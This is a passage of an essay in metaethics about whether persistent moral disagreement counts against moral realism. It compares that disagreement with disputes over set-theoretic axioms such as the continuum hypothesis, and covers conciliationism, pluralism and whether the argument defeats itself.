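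Her principle resembles conciliationism, the view that you should give up a belief, or at least become less confident of it, when you learn that a peer disagrees. A peer is someone as well placed as you are to get the answer right. Suppose you and a peer each answer a yes-or-no question, with independent 80% chances of being right. The chance that you are right and your peer is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the reverse is equally likely. So once you know that you disagree, your chance of being right falls from 80% to 50%.

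Defenders of the opposite view, steadfastness, think you may sometimes keep your belief, for example because you have reasoned correctly and your peer hasn't. Critics call this dogmatic. *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* answers that a steadfast person can show humility through level-splitting beliefs. Roughly, she might keep believing that meat-eating is wrong while doubting that this is the rational thing to believe, though that is an uncomfortable position to defend to somebody else.

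Even if conciliationism is right, it can't show much about realism. It tells us to be unsure who is right, but it gives the same advice to two people who get different answers to a sum, which still has a right answer. It also concerns only what we know now. The epistemologist Richard Feldman called the result "a kind of contingent real-world skepticism", since the disagreement might end or one side might find a better argument. Nor does it cast doubt on beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. Error theorists reject even these, but there are few of them, and McGrath herself treats being an outlier as a reason not to count someone as a peer.

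McGrath therefore needs questions on which informed opinion is fairly evenly divided, and there may be fewer than she supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Boespflug (2025) indicating that several debates in applied ethics have a clear majority position. Capital punishment seems to be one such debate, since about 75% of respondents to Bourget and Chalmers's survey leaned towards calling it impermissible and 18% towards calling it permissible. Eating meat is a better example for her, since 48% leaned towards eating meat and other animal products, 27% towards vegetarianism and 18% towards veganism.

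How much a majority proves depends on whether its members made up their minds separately. Suppose 100 philosophers each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they split 80 to 20. If their judgments are independent and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 170,000 to one that the 80 are right. But philosophers read the same books and tend to have similar politics, so 80 of them may amount to a handful of independent opinions. And if each had a 45% chance of being right, the same calculation would show that the 20 were more likely to be right.

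### Set theorists

Moore thought moral disagreement was like disagreement about a sum. In a passage that Clarke-Doane (2024) quotes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, Moore imagines a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he mistakenly took 5 + 7 to be 25. The only difference, Moore wrote, is that in ethics it is much harder to persuade the man that he has made a mistake. The obvious objection is that mathematicians, unlike moral philosophers, can prove things.

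Clarke-Doane answers that a proof shows only what follows from the axioms, and mathematicians disagree about the axioms too. The most common foundation for mathematics is ZFC, a list of axioms about sets. One of them rules out sets that contain themselves. The logician George Boolos thought such sets would be "pathological", while Peter Aczel thought the ban shut out exciting ideas. In more familiar mathematics, Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has another one after it.

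The best-known dispute is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if their members pair off exactly, as the whole numbers do with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on). Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers can't be paired off with the real numbers, which correspond to all the points on a line, so there are more real numbers. His continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC can't disprove the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it either. Mathematicians would need a new axiom to settle it. Hugh Woodin has been working towards one that would make the hypothesis true, while a rival axiom called Martin's maximum would make it false.

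Clarke-Doane argues that disagreement about the axioms should be measured among people who have an opinion about them, which most people don't. This is his reply to the objection that such disputes involve only a few specialists, whereas everybody argues about morality. He adds that self-interest and religion seldom affect opinions about infinite sets. In this respect the mathematical realist is worse off than the moral realist, who can attribute many disagreements to bias, Enoch's favourite explanation. It is much harder to say what might be biasing Woodin's opponents.

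If he is right, anyone who rejects moral realism because of disagreement should also reject mathematical realism. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, accepts that mathematicians disagree this deeply but thinks mathematical realists have a reply that moral realists lack. They can adopt pluralism, the view that there are many equally real universes of sets. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others, so Woodin and his opponents may each be describing something real. Their apparent dispute about the truth would then be a dispute about which universe is more beautiful or more useful to study.

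Geometry gives a simpler example. Given a straight line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one line through the point that never meets the first, while hyperbolic geometry allows many. Clarke-Doane notes that even a firm realist about mathematics can say that each geometry is true of its own kind of line, without having to find out which kind is the real one.

Jonas thinks this can't work for ethics. Suppose Peter thinks death is the right punishment for people who murder for pleasure, and Mary thinks life imprisonment is. If each is right in a "moral universe" made up of the values of a culture, the result is relativism. If a moral universe is instead a complete set of objective moral facts, a realist has to say that only one such set is correct. People also use moral claims to decide what to do. A judge can't both execute a murderer and imprison him for life, whereas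 two set theorists can explore different universes for the rest of their careers.

Jonas argues that she only has to show that pluralism is a coherent option, rather than that it is true, because then a realist about mathematics isn't forced to say that one side has made a mistake. But her reply seems to leave out arithmetic. She accepts that a realist can't let claims about the ordinary whole numbers be true in one universe and false in another. So if Nelson meant those numbers, a realist about arithmetic has to say that either he or his critics are wrong, just as a moral realist has to say that either Peter or Mary is wrong. Jonas could answer that hardly anyone sides with Nelson, but a moral realist could likewise answer that hardly anyone defends torturing people for fun.

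Clarke-Doane has since extended pluralism to ethics. He makes an exception for arithmetic, about which he thinks there is a single truth (Clarke-Doane 2024, *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*). Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, explains that Clarke-Doane separates "bare-bones realism" from objectivism, the further claim that only one of the rival theories is true. On this view there could be mind-independent facts about both ought and ought-twin, and Peter and Mary could each be right about one of them. Jonas would not call that moral realism. Whatever we call it, the pluralist facts don't settle what sentence the judge should give.

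### Whether the argument defeats itself

Philosophers also disagree about disagreement. Conciliationism has able opponents, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice should become less confident in it. Arguments from lasting disagreement to anti-realism have a similar problem, as the case of Caligula showed. Russ Shafer-Landau objects that if lasting disagreement meant there was no truth to be found, there would be no truth anywhere in philosophy, yet free actions surely either exist or don't.

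The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of this charge. In the first, an argument commits its defenders to denying its own conclusion. For example, if disagreement made every claim in ethics false and did the same in metaethics, the error theory would be false too. In the second, an argument only commits its defenders to thinking that they aren't justified in believing one of its premises. This is less serious, because the premise could still be true, but it is awkward for anyone trying to persuade others, who can reasonably ask why they should accept a premise that its defender thinks nobody is justified in believing.

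Anti-realists usually answer that ethics is different. Mackie thought so because he traced scientific disagreement to poor evidence. That explanation doesn't obviously work for philosophy, where people have all read the same articles. Enoch also notes that Mackie was willing to say most people are wrong about metaphysics, since they believe in objective values. It isn't clear why he should have been more reluctant to say many are wrong about ethics.

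Another answer is that some philosophical disputes are merely verbal. William Alston suggested that epistemologists who argue about when a belief is "justified" are talking about different things. If so, their failure to agree doesn't cast doubt on what any of them says. Peter and Mary can't settle their quarrel this way, because even after they agree on what their words mean, they will want different things to happen to the murderer.

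The anti-realist can also combine the argument from disagreement with the evolutionary debunking argument. Natural selection may have favoured moral beliefs whether or not they were true, and the variety of moral codes is some evidence that these beliefs depend more on people's circumstances than on the truth. The same suspicion needn't extend to our judgments about evidence, because an animal that misjudged its evidence would often have died. But natural selection could have tested only simple judgments of that kind, such as whether a rustle in the grass means a lion. Whether to trust yourself when an equally good philosopher disagrees is a much newer question, and our ancestors' survival is little evidence that we are good at answering it.
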